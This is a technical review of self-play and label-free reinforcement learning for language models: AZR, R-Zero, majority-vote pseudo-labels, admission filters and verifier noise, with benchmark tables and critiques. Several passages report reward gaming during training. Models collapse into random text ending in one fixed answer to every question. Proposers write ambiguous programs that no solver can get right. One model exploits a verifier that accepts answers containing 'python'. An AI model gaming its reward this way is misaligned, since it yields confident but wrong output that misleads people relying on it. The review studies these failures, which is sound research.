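Zhao and colleagues argue that AZR transfers across fields unusually well. They compare the maths gains of its two 7-billion-parameter models with an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on existing coding problems. However, the models compared were not all trained from the same starting model.

The coding projects were AceCoder, which used 22,000 problems, and CodeR1, which used 2,000 or 12,000. AceCoder trained each starting model twice, once with a reward model and once with a rule-based reward. For maths, SimpleRL-Zoo used 8,500 problems, and Open-Reasoner-Zero used 57,000 from maths and science. The table groups their results by the version of Qwen2.5-7B each project started from. Qwen's developers had already trained the "instruct" version to follow instructions.

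| Starting version | Training | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 |
| Coder | AceCoder, reward model | 57.3 | 27.5 |
| Coder | AceCoder, rule | 60.0 | 28.5 |
| Coder | AZR | 61.6 | 39.1 |
| General | None | 52.0 | 27.5 |
| General | SimpleRL-Zoo | 54.0 | 38.5 |
| General | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 55.6 | 41.6 |
| General | AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 |
| Instruct | None | 56.3 | 37.0 |
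| Instruct | AceCoder, reward model | 58.3 | 37.4 |
| Instruct | AceCoder, rule | 55.4 | 36.9 |
| Instruct | CodeR1, 2,000 problems | 60.5 | 35.6 |
| Instruct | CodeR1, 12,000 problems | 61.3 | 33.5 |

Four of the six code-trained models started from the instruct version, which already scored 37.0 in maths. They had little easy improvement left to make, and three of them got slightly worse. The two that started from the coder version gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. AZR gained 15.2 from the coder version, which is still far more, so the claim holds in this fairer comparison, but the comparison relies on two models from one project. AZR also trained for more steps than is usual for such models and used its own update rule. The paper doesn't test AZR's training procedure on a fixed set of human-written coding problems, which would show how much the self-written ones contributed.

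The comparison with maths training is in some ways more impressive. Starting from the general version and training only on code, AZR reached 38.4 in maths, almost matching the 38.5 that SimpleRL-Zoo reached after training on 8,500 maths problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 41.6 from the same start. The highest maths averages in the paper came from Oat-Zero (44.3) and PRIME-Zero (45.8). Both trained on maths problems and, according to the paper's appendix, started from a version of Qwen specialised in maths.

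AZR's claim to the best overall result also depends on the starting version. Starting from the coder version, AZR averages 50.4 across coding and maths, against 48.6 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model. But the coder version already scored 4.6 points higher in coding than the general version before AZR training. When AZR starts from the general version, as Open-Reasoner-Zero did, it averages 46.8, which is 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero.

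### Which parts of the loop matter

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of AZR one at a time and retrained the general 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 |
| Deduction only | 54.6 | 32.0 |
| Deduction and abduction | 54.2 | 33.3 |
| No earlier problems shown to the proposer | 54.4 | 33.1 |
| Proposer role not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 |
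| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 |

The trained versions' coding averages all lie within one point of each other, and the versions differ clearly only in maths. Removing induction lowered the coding score by one point and the maths score by five, even though induction is the task closest to writing code. Showing the proposer earlier problems raised the maths score by about five points, perhaps because it made the problems more varied.

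Training the model to write problems seems to matter less. When it wrote problems on request but was trained only on solving them, its maths score still rose by 8.5 points, compared with 10.9 when it was trained on both. The 2.4-point difference is about what four extra correct AIME answers would add to the average, and the paper reports no repeat runs, so the difference could be chance. Most of the gain therefore came from practice on a varied supply of valid code problems and did not depend on the model learning to write better ones.

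A trained proposer writes harder problems over time. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran AZR's code on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models. They sampled 800 deduction problems from different points in training and had the 7-billion-parameter model attempt each one eight times, before and after AZR training. Later problems had lower solve rates and drew longer answers. The trained model varied its answer length more with difficulty, giving shorter answers to easy problems. But the harder problems did not clearly lead to new abilities, because the models without AZR training caught up when allowed many attempts per problem.

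### Reruns and a small reproduction

*reproducing absolute zero* (Wingard) describes a three-person team's attempt to reproduce AZR in about five days, as their final project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. The team used a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced general Python programs with one kind of arithmetic problem, finding modular inverses. (The inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3×5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.) They limited the size of the numbers so that the model could solve about a quarter of the starting problems.

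Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 epochs, or rounds of training, but this is weak evidence for self-play. Until about step 180, the proposer kept making formatting errors, and each time it did, the solver practised on problems prepared in advance. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from ordinary RLVR on those prepared problems. Once the proposer learned the format, held-out accuracy dropped. Wingard thinks the drop might have been temporary, but the run was too short to tell.

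In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested AZR on a much larger scale. As a comparison for their own method, they ran AZR's public code on four other base models: two newer Qwen models and two OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama. They used seven maths benchmarks and four of general reasoning, including graduate-level science questions, which are further from code than anything in the original evaluation.

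| Model | Maths before | Maths after | General before | General after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.3 | 46.4 | 27.9 | 30.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.6 | 33.2 | 35.9 | 3.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 18.5 | 24.5 | 8.1 | 16.8 | 7.0 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 26.1 | 34.3 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 8.9 |

AZR improved all four models in both fields, so its benefits are not limited to Qwen2.5. The maths gains of 4 to 8 points are smaller than the 11 and 15 that Zhao and colleagues found with 7-billion-parameter models, although the benchmarks differ. The rerun in *DARC* also found a smaller gain, of 2.9 points overall for Qwen3-8B-Base.

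The OctoThinker models gained most, but at least part of their apparent transfer from code to science must come from learning to finish with an answer. One of the four general-reasoning tests, GPQA-Diamond, is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Before training, the two models scored 3.5% and 15.7%, which suggests that they often gave no usable answer. After training, the smaller one scored 19.2%, still below chance. Its maths gain was uneven, as three quarters of it came from the school problems of GSM8K.

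Liu and colleagues also trained each model on questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. This gave overall gains of 7.2 and 2.6 points for the Qwen models and 6.3 and 7.7 points for the OctoThinker models. AZR did better on three of the four models, without using a stronger model.

The released AZR models look weaker beside a model that has had conventional training. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared both 7-billion-parameter versions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tests that Zhao and colleagues had not used:

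| Test | AZR, general | AZR, coder | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.0 | 83.4 | 90.2 |
| MATH, hardest level | 32.8 | 40.1 | 49.7 |
| TabMWP (maths problems with tables) | 68.8 | 78.5 | 91.9 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.1 | 8.5 | 18.1 |

Both AZR models slightly outscored the instruct model on the original six maths benchmarks, but here they trail it on every test, by 6 to 23 points. A model can therefore match an instruct model on one set of maths benchmarks and not on another. Qi and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, and the instruct model had the advantage of training on about a million worked examples and 150,000 reinforcement-learning problems. They also give no scores for the models from which AZR started, so the gap doesn't show that AZR failed to help on these tests.

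## Problems marked by the model's own majority vote

A Python interpreter can determine what a program returns, but it can't answer most maths problems stated in words. Without a verifier, a trainer can have the solver attempt each problem several times and treat its most common answer, called the pseudo-label, as correct. Every attempt that matches the pseudo-label receives the reward.

Majority voting relies on the correct answer being more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers and the solver makes 11 independent attempts. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being correct, the majority is correct 75% of the time, so the vote is more reliable than a single attempt. If each attempt has only a 40% chance, the majority is correct 25% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

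### The R-Zero loop

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used voting to train a model on maths problems of its own. They start with two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver, and train them in turns. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. Its instructions ask for a new problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each problem ten times, and the proposer's reward depends on how many of the answers agree.
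2. The proposer writes 8,000 problems. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. An admission filter keeps a problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
4. The solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining problems while the proposer stays fixed. An answer that matches the pseudo-label earns 1, and any other answer earns 0.

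The proposer's reward for a correctly formatted problem is

reward = max(0, 1 − 2|a − 1/2| − r)

where a is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, and r is a penalty for repetition. Without the penalty, the reward is 1 when five answers match, 0.6 when three or seven match, and 0 when all ten match. To calculate the penalty, R-Zero groups the problems in a batch by similar wording, and r is the group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128, each problem in a group of 32 therefore loses 0.25.

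Huang and colleagues aim for one half because the variance of the solver's rewards peaks there. However, *a* measures agreement among the solver's attempts, and it equals the solve rate only if the most common answer is correct. If five attempts make the same mistake, the proposer gets the same reward as if five attempts were correct.

The filter is meant to help with this, since very low agreement is often a sign of an ambiguous problem or an unreliable label. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the average score fell by less than one point in maths but by about six points in general reasoning. However, the filter's upper limit also discards the problems on which the solver's answers agree most, where the majority vote is often most reliable.

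### Gains in mathematics and general reasoning

Huang and colleagues tested four models on seven maths benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and BBEH). As a control, they trained each solver on problems from an untrained proposer. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Field | Before | Untrained proposer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
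| Qwen3-4B-Base | Maths | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Maths | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | Maths | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Maths | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | General | 21.9 | 26.3 | 29.7 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | General | 29.6 | 31.3 | 32.8 | 33.3 | 33.4 |
| OctoThinker-3B | General | 7.5 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
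| OctoThinker-8B | General | 11.7 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 23.0 |

Every model improved in both fields, but the second and third rounds together added only 0.7 to 1.6 points in maths. The gains also varied by benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 11 to 15 points on each of AMC, Minerva and MATH-500, but its AIME 2025 score, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, fell from 6.2% to 4.3%.

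Although the proposer's instructions ask for maths problems, the gains in general reasoning may not show transfer to distant fields. Much of the gain appeared with the untrained proposer. For OctoThinker-8B, this was 9.6 of the 11.3 points, mainly because its MMLU-Pro score doubled from 20.2% to 41.5%. As in the AZR rerun, OctoThinker probably learned mainly to give its answers in a usable form. The size of the Qwen gain is also uncertain. A table in the version of the paper published at ICLR 2026 lists the smaller Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score after training as 55.5% instead of 51.5%, which would raise its general gain from 7.9 to 9.2 points.

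Training on self-written problems may also prepare a model to learn from human-written ones. Huang and colleagues further trained models from the R-Zero rounds on a labelled set of maths problems. The best of these models scored 2.35 points higher than the base model trained on the labelled set alone, although it had also received more training.

### Pseudo-labels become less accurate

Huang and colleagues checked how often the vote was right by comparing the pseudo-labels with answers from stronger models. They used GPT-4o on 200 problems from each of the first three rounds, and Gemini in a second check that covered a fourth round. They also tried R-Zero with a single network in both roles. All results below are for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

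| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
| Correct labels, according to Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
| Maths average | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Correct labels with a single network (Gemini) | 63% | 47% | 33% | 34% |
| Maths average with a single network | 47.3 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 |

The two checks differ by 8 to 14 points, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but both show a steep decline. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder problems. The first-round solver matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of first-round problems and 47% of third-round problems. Ambiguous or badly posed problems would also lower the match rate, so it doesn't show how much of the decline comes from difficulty. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that the decline is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

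The maths average rose for three rounds and fell in the fourth, the same round in which Fan and colleagues saw the proposer's questions get easier. Label accuracy alone does not explain the timing. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the third, when 49% were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-written data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

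When a single network both wrote and solved the problems, its average maths score peaked after the first round, and the labels were less accurate throughout than with separate networks. Huang and colleagues suggest that a network is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

### Other rewards without an answer key

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer only a topic, such as algebra word problems. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver is rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own answers, and the proposer gets a reward of 1 unless those answers are all the same or all different. For code, the proposer writes five tests with each problem, and the solver's reward is the fraction of those tests its solution passes.

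*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended requests, for which even a majority vote is impractical. A separate reward model scores each answer, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's score is low. The starting model also rates the quality of each exchange on a seven-point scale, and both roles receive this rating as extra reward.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model afresh for each difficult programming problem. The proposer reads the target problem and writes related practice problems, each with a reference program. Running that program on test inputs gives the expected outputs, much as in AZR. The proposer's reward peaks at a solve rate of one half, as in R-Zero, but here the solve rate is measured by running code.

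| Method | Source of the solver's reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Questioning, arithmetic | Majority vote | 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication |
| Self-Questioning, algebra | Majority vote | 44.0% to 60.0% on 100 linear-equation problems |
| Self-Questioning, code | Tests written by the proposer | 32.0% to 39.1% on 123 Codeforces problems |
| Language Self-Play | Reward model and self-rated quality | 40.6% of comparisons won against the starting model |
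| Test-Time Self-Play | Outputs of the proposer's reference program | Gain of 35 percentage points on 28 programming problems |

The Self-Questioning results come from 3-billion-parameter Qwen models and tests very close to the training topics. Part of the gain came from learning the answer format. When Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues rewarded the model for its answer format instead of for agreeing with the majority vote, it still reached 82.6% in multiplication and 55.3% in algebra. Format practice could therefore account for about 11 of the 16 points gained in algebra. The gain in multiplication is better evidence that voting helps.

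Language Self-Play's 40.6% win rate is an improvement because the comparisons allow ties, and a model compared with itself would win about a third of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions, with the same reward model, won 40.9%. The proposer can therefore replace a set of written instructions, but the method still depends on an external reward model. That reward can also lead to bad output. In some runs without the quality rating, the exchanges turned into nonsense, and with another reward model the solver answered most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful.

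Test-Time Self-Play improved its starting model, Qwen3-8B, with no feedback on the target problems. These were 28 LiveCodeBench problems, each of which Qwen3-8B solved in 0.2% to 69% of attempts before this training. The gain was close to zero on the nine it had solved in at most 10% of attempts. The result also shows a narrower kind of generalisation than a benchmark score usually measures, because the proposer had read each test problem and written practice problems based on it.

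### How a shared mistake becomes unanimous

Consider the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, but eight numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33. Suppose that six of ten attempts forget the overlap and answer 41, three correctly answer 33, and one miscounts the overlap and answers 37. GRPO then produces these advantages:

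| Answer | Attempts | Advantage with the majority label | Advantage with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 6 | +0.82 | −0.65 |
| 33 | 3 | −1.22 | +1.53 |
| 37 | 1 | −1.22 | −0.65 |

Training on the majority vote makes the common mistake more likely and the correct answer less likely. The problem would also pass R-Zero's filter and earn its proposer a reward of 0.8 before any repetition penalty.

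He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe what happens when such updates continue. If p is the probability of the majority answer, one ideal update changes it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) ÷ (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its previous behaviour. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor each time. If that factor is 2, the probability of answering 41 goes from 60% to 75%, 86%, 92% and 96% in four updates. The probability of answering 33 drops from 30% to 3%.

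At that point, all ten attempts will agree on 41 about two times in three. Every attempt then earns full reward, although none is correct. Because the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model gets no signal to correct the mistake. R-Zero's filter would discard the problem because the answers are unanimous, which prevents further training on the error but does not undo it.

Real updates are smaller than the ideal ones, but He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer still approaches 1, provided that the same answer stays most common and each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. Both proofs treat each problem separately and apply whether or not the majority answer is correct. In an experiment in *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was trained on AIME 2024 problems. Its answers converged much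 faster with majority labels than with the true answers, but the extra agreement did not make it more accurate.

### What happens in longer runs

Two studies followed training on majority-vote labels for longer. They used human-written problems with known answers, so only the source of the labels changed.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three problem sets, with 32 attempts per problem. When the model trained on MATH or on old AIME problems, majority voting led to about the same peak score on newer AIME and AMC problems as true answers did. When it trained on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, the held-out score with voting rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. With true answers, the score kept improving gradually, and the peak with voting was about 75% of that run's final score.

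As the score collapsed, the model's reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This is worse than settling on a wrong answer to one problem, but the same reward causes both. Identical answers always agree, so a model that gives one answer to every question gets the highest possible reward.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems. At first, voting matched or beat training with true answers on three benchmarks. They then varied the main training settings for voting and four other rewards that rely only on the model's own outputs, such as its confidence. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and training collapsed at around 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

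Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model's answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour much. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong still improved the AIME 2024 score, so a higher held-out score is not good evidence that the labels were right.

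Neither study had a proposer. R-Zero's decline in its fourth round, after only 45 steps of solver training, suggests that self-written problems may make the collapse happen sooner. But the models, batches and labelling schedules differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Where the majority is usually right

The best defence of voting is that it helps when the model's most common answer is usually correct, and that trainers can choose problems where this is so. Shafayat and colleagues tested this by keeping only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Training on the majority vote then stayed stable through three passes over the data and did nearly as well as training on the full set with true answers. Choosing problems by how often the model's answers agreed also worked, and this does not require an answer key.

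Training was also more stable when the starting model labelled every problem once, before training, and those labels stayed fixed. The results were about as good as with constantly updated labels, and the model did not collapse in the same way. Another safeguard is to use a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. One per cent of the DAPO problems was enough to find a stopping point close to peak performance on the other tests.

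He et al. examined more closely whether a model's initial preference predicts the outcome. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement with the majority vote. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

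They also compared models by how many steps of training by majority vote passed before fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. This took 34 steps for OLMo-2-7B, 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and 383 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Models that took longer to reach this point also gained more from ordinary RLVR with true answers. On AIME 2024, these three gained 0.4, 1.0 and 17.1 points respectively. The pattern held across all seven models tested, but five were Qwen models, so differences between model families may explain part of it.

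Newer methods add safeguards to the vote. *Co-Rewarding* (Zhang et al., 2026) looks for agreement across related versions of a question and uses a slowly changing copy of the model as a teacher. It remained stable in its tests and sometimes matched or beat training with true answers. *RESTRAIN* (Yu et al., 2026) nearly matched training with true answers. But as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, agreement gives no independent guarantee that an answer is correct, and these safeguards do not change that.

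Yoshiyama and colleagues measured most directly when a majority vote can be trusted. They sampled programs from Qwen3-8B for their 28 LiveCodeBench problems and grouped those that behaved alike. When the largest group was correct, choosing a program by vote did slightly better than Test-Time Self-Play. When the correct group was the second largest, the vote's accuracy dropped sharply, and when it ranked third or lower, the vote failed. The experiment used voting to choose answers, not to train a model, but in training a wrong choice would become a wrong pseudo-label.

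The correct answer was the most common one for all ten problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least 43% of the time, and for none of the 18 that it solved less than 30% of the time. A self-generated curriculum that relies on voting gets its largest updates from problems the model solves about half the time, but if the proposer makes them only a little harder than that, the most common answer is often wrong.

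## Filtering which problems are admitted

Most of the methods so far discard some of the problems their models write. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this admission filter in *Survive or Collapse* and concluded that it matters more than the reward. Training stayed stable with a strict filter, even when the solver's reward depended only on agreement among its own answers. No reward they tried kept training on Python stable without a strict filter.

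### Seven combinations of reward and filter

The experiments use Qwen3-4B-Base in a loop modelled on AZR. The same network writes and solves the problems, and the only task is predicting the output of a Python program. The solver attempts each problem 16 times. In some runs, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the interpreter's output, which is the true answer. In others, an answer shared by k of the 16 attempts earns k/16.

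The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solve rate over eight further attempts. Some runs score those attempts against the true answer, and others against the output the proposer predicted. The filter, as in AZR, admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Without the filter, every response that the system can parse enters the pool.

Pu and colleagues repeated the runs in an artificial language with 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else, applied to two integers. Each expression gives either an integer or an error, and the model had not seen the syntax during pretraining.

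| Filter | Proposer scored with | Solver rewarded for | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True answers | True answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | True answers | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own answers | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True answers | True answers | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own answers | True answers | 0.6% | 58% |
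| Off | True answers | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own answers | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

The Python column covers the trained task, predicting outputs. The filtered runs also improved at predicting inputs and writing code, while the unfiltered runs collapsed on both. The results in the artificial language are less clear-cut because the filtered runs gained only seven to ten points, and each score has a sampling error of about four points, being based on 150 held-out expressions.

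### Why correct answers were not enough

Surprisingly, the solver collapsed in Python even when its reward came from the interpreter. Without the filter, the proposer began to write programs whose output depends on how Python orders a set, how it displays decimals or what else the program changes while running. Suppose a program turns a set of three words into a list. Python can order the words differently each time it starts, so the answer key records one of several possible lists. Even a solver that traces the program correctly will often give a different list and receive no reward.

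The proposer's reward encourages such programs. Pu and colleagues' formula gives the proposer the maximum reward of 1 for a problem that the solver never gets right, whereas AZR gives it no reward.

This explains why the solver stopped learning, but not why it lost the ability it started with. An uninformative reward should have left accuracy near 14%, but it fell below 1%. Because the same network writes and solves the problems, learning to write strange programs may also have made its answers worse, but no experiment separates the two effects.

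An expression in the artificial language can't have two different outputs, so the true answer is a fair test even without a filter. The two unfiltered runs with this reward ended at 50% and 58%, close to the starting 53%. Pu and colleagues call the filter redundant in this case. The filter may still have helped the solver learn, since the filtered run with the same rewards as the 50% run reached 61%.

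The runs rewarded for agreement collapsed in both languages because the solver's attempts came to agree on wrong answers, a problem that also affects majority voting. Within about 200 steps in Python, nearly all the attempts gave the same wrong answer, so the agreement reward exceeded true accuracy by almost the maximum possible amount. With the filter on and neither role using true answers, the gap between reward and accuracy stayed near zero.

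A strict filter may only delay this failure. The runs in *Survive or Collapse* lasted at most 700 steps, and training with majority voting on human-written problems took several hundred steps or more to collapse.

### A better-informed proposer and a faster collapse

When Python runs were unfiltered and rewarded the solver for agreement, the run collapsed faster if the proposer was scored with true answers. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that access to true answers leads the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts most easily converge. The true answers influence only which problems the solver sees, and the solver is still rewarded for any shared answer, right or wrong.

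This explanation is incomplete. The filter admits only programs that run reliably, yet the same two rewards gave 67% accuracy with the filter on, so clean programs can't cause the collapse by themselves. Pu and colleagues also say that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, which would suggest that a proposer writing cleaner problems should slow the collapse. In the artificial language, the run with the better-informed proposer finished higher, at 38% against 18%. The evidence for the paradox is therefore only the difference in how fast two Python runs collapsed.

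### Letting some invalid problems through

Pu and colleagues next varied how strict the filter was. They used the Python setup in which neither role has true answers, and admitted each program that failed the check with a fixed probability, called the leak rate. They tested seven leak rates from 0% to 100%.

The first sign of trouble appeared at a leak rate of 5%, where the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44 during training. Held-out accuracy on output prediction at that rate was 66.8%, compared with 67.4% without leaks. It was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 20%, but only 0.4% at 40%.

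A second measure, which averages over easier problems and other tasks, largely hid the near-total loss of the skill the model was practising. At a leak rate of 40%, this average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%. It fell below its starting value only at a leak rate of 70%, from 31.6% to 30.5%.

Separate scores for each task would have exposed the failure, and so would a comparison with training without leaks. Without leaks the mixed average reached 61.9%, so at 40% the run had lost nearly all of the gain that training could provide. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives a similar example from training without answer keys. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% from unsolved to solved, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

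The share of bad problems in the pool depends on both the leak rate and how many bad problems the proposer writes. If half of the proposer's programs are invalid and 40% of those pass the filter, about 29% of the admitted problems are invalid. If 90% of its programs are invalid, the same leak rate raises that share to 78%. Pu and colleagues suggest that bad problems in the pool lead the proposer to write more of them, which could explain why accuracy drops so suddenly.

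### Running out of usable problems

A strict filter kept training stable but did not keep the solver improving. With true answers for both roles, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It rose more slowly until about step 440, as the solver practised on problems already in the pool, and then levelled off. In the run without true answers, fewer than 1% of new proposals were still usable late in training.

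Few proposals suited the solver's current ability, and this limited the usable share more than the validity check did. Leak rates of up to 20% did not make more proposals usable. The usable share rose only in runs where the solver had already collapsed, because a weaker solver finds more problems difficult. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, based on experiments with another self-play coding task, that such loops often level off because they produce more data without giving the solver more to learn.

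Pu and colleagues also trained for 150 steps without leaks and then relaxed the filter to a leak rate of 5%. This run did about as well as the strictly filtered one until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strict run. At step 500 the scores were 48.1% and 68.6%.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, in which a 5% leak rate from the beginning lowered performance by less than one point. Either relaxing the filter late is particularly harmful or results vary a lot between runs. Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show which explanation is right.

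### Noisy verifiers and fixed problems

Other research suggests that RLVR can tolerate many errors when the problems stay fixed. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a verifier's quality as

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that marks at random has J = 0. In the paper's model of GRPO, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore favours correct answers when J is positive and wrong answers when J is negative. Lowering J while it stays positive mainly slows training.

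They tested this by randomly changing the marks on about 10,000 programming problems. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, started at about 12.8%, and each result is an average over five runs:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
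| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. Each reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so with reversal probability p, the average update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2p. Average scores stayed within one point of clean training up to p = 20% and within about two points at 30%, although the margins of error allow larger losses. Scores dropped substantially at 40% and above.

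Pu and colleagues equate J with 1 minus their leak rate and conclude that self-play needs a much higher J, because accuracy collapsed at a leak rate of 40%, where J is 0.6. The comparison is loose because their J describes a filter that admits bad problems, while Rad and colleagues' J describes a verifier that gives wrong marks. The leak experiment also marked the solver's answers by agreement, without a verifier. A direct test would put the same marking errors into a self-play loop and into training on fixed problems.

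Random errors are also the least harmful kind. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter model as judge, the score peaked at 0.70 and then fell, while clean training peaked at 0.90. The judge's marks kept rising as the score fell. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs, because a model can learn to produce whatever a verifier wrongly accepts. They describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. The ambiguous programs in *Survive or Collapse* are closer to this case than to random noise, because the proposer can learn to write more of them.

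### Filtering games by whether they launch

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that strict filtering can help a model generalise, although its method is not self-play. The model does not write the problems, which are short descriptions of video games from a benchmark. It responds with complete projects for the game engine Godot, and the filter selects among these answers.

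The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects from ten families of games. In each of three rounds, the latest model wrote eight projects for each game description. The researchers added the projects that launched without errors to the reference set, then retrained the base model on the combined set by supervised fine-tuning. They tested on 25 descriptions from four unseen families (horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter games). The share of projects that launched without errors rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2%. Three repetitions with different random seeds ended at 43.7% on average.

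A project can launch without being the game described. According to a separate AI judge not used in training, the share of projects that both launched and matched their description rose from 5.0% to 14.4%.

The controls are good evidence that the filter's strictness mattered. A looser check, which only opened the project and quit, accepted 887 of 888 candidates, of which 73 passed the strict check. Training on the same number of projects selected by the looser check left the launch rate at 8.6%, so the first-round gain disappeared. Replacing these projects with extra copies of the reference projects lowered the rate to 5.6%.

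The same researchers tested how a loose filter affects training on competitive programming problems, using Qwen3-4B. Held-out accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all the solutions in the added training set were correct, by 3.6 when half were, and by 1.9 when a quarter were. The gain shrank roughly in proportion to the share of correct solutions, without the sudden collapse seen in self-play. The loops in this experiment have no proposer that can respond to a loose filter by writing worse problems, but they also use a different training method, so the contrast alone doesn't show that the proposer causes the collapse.

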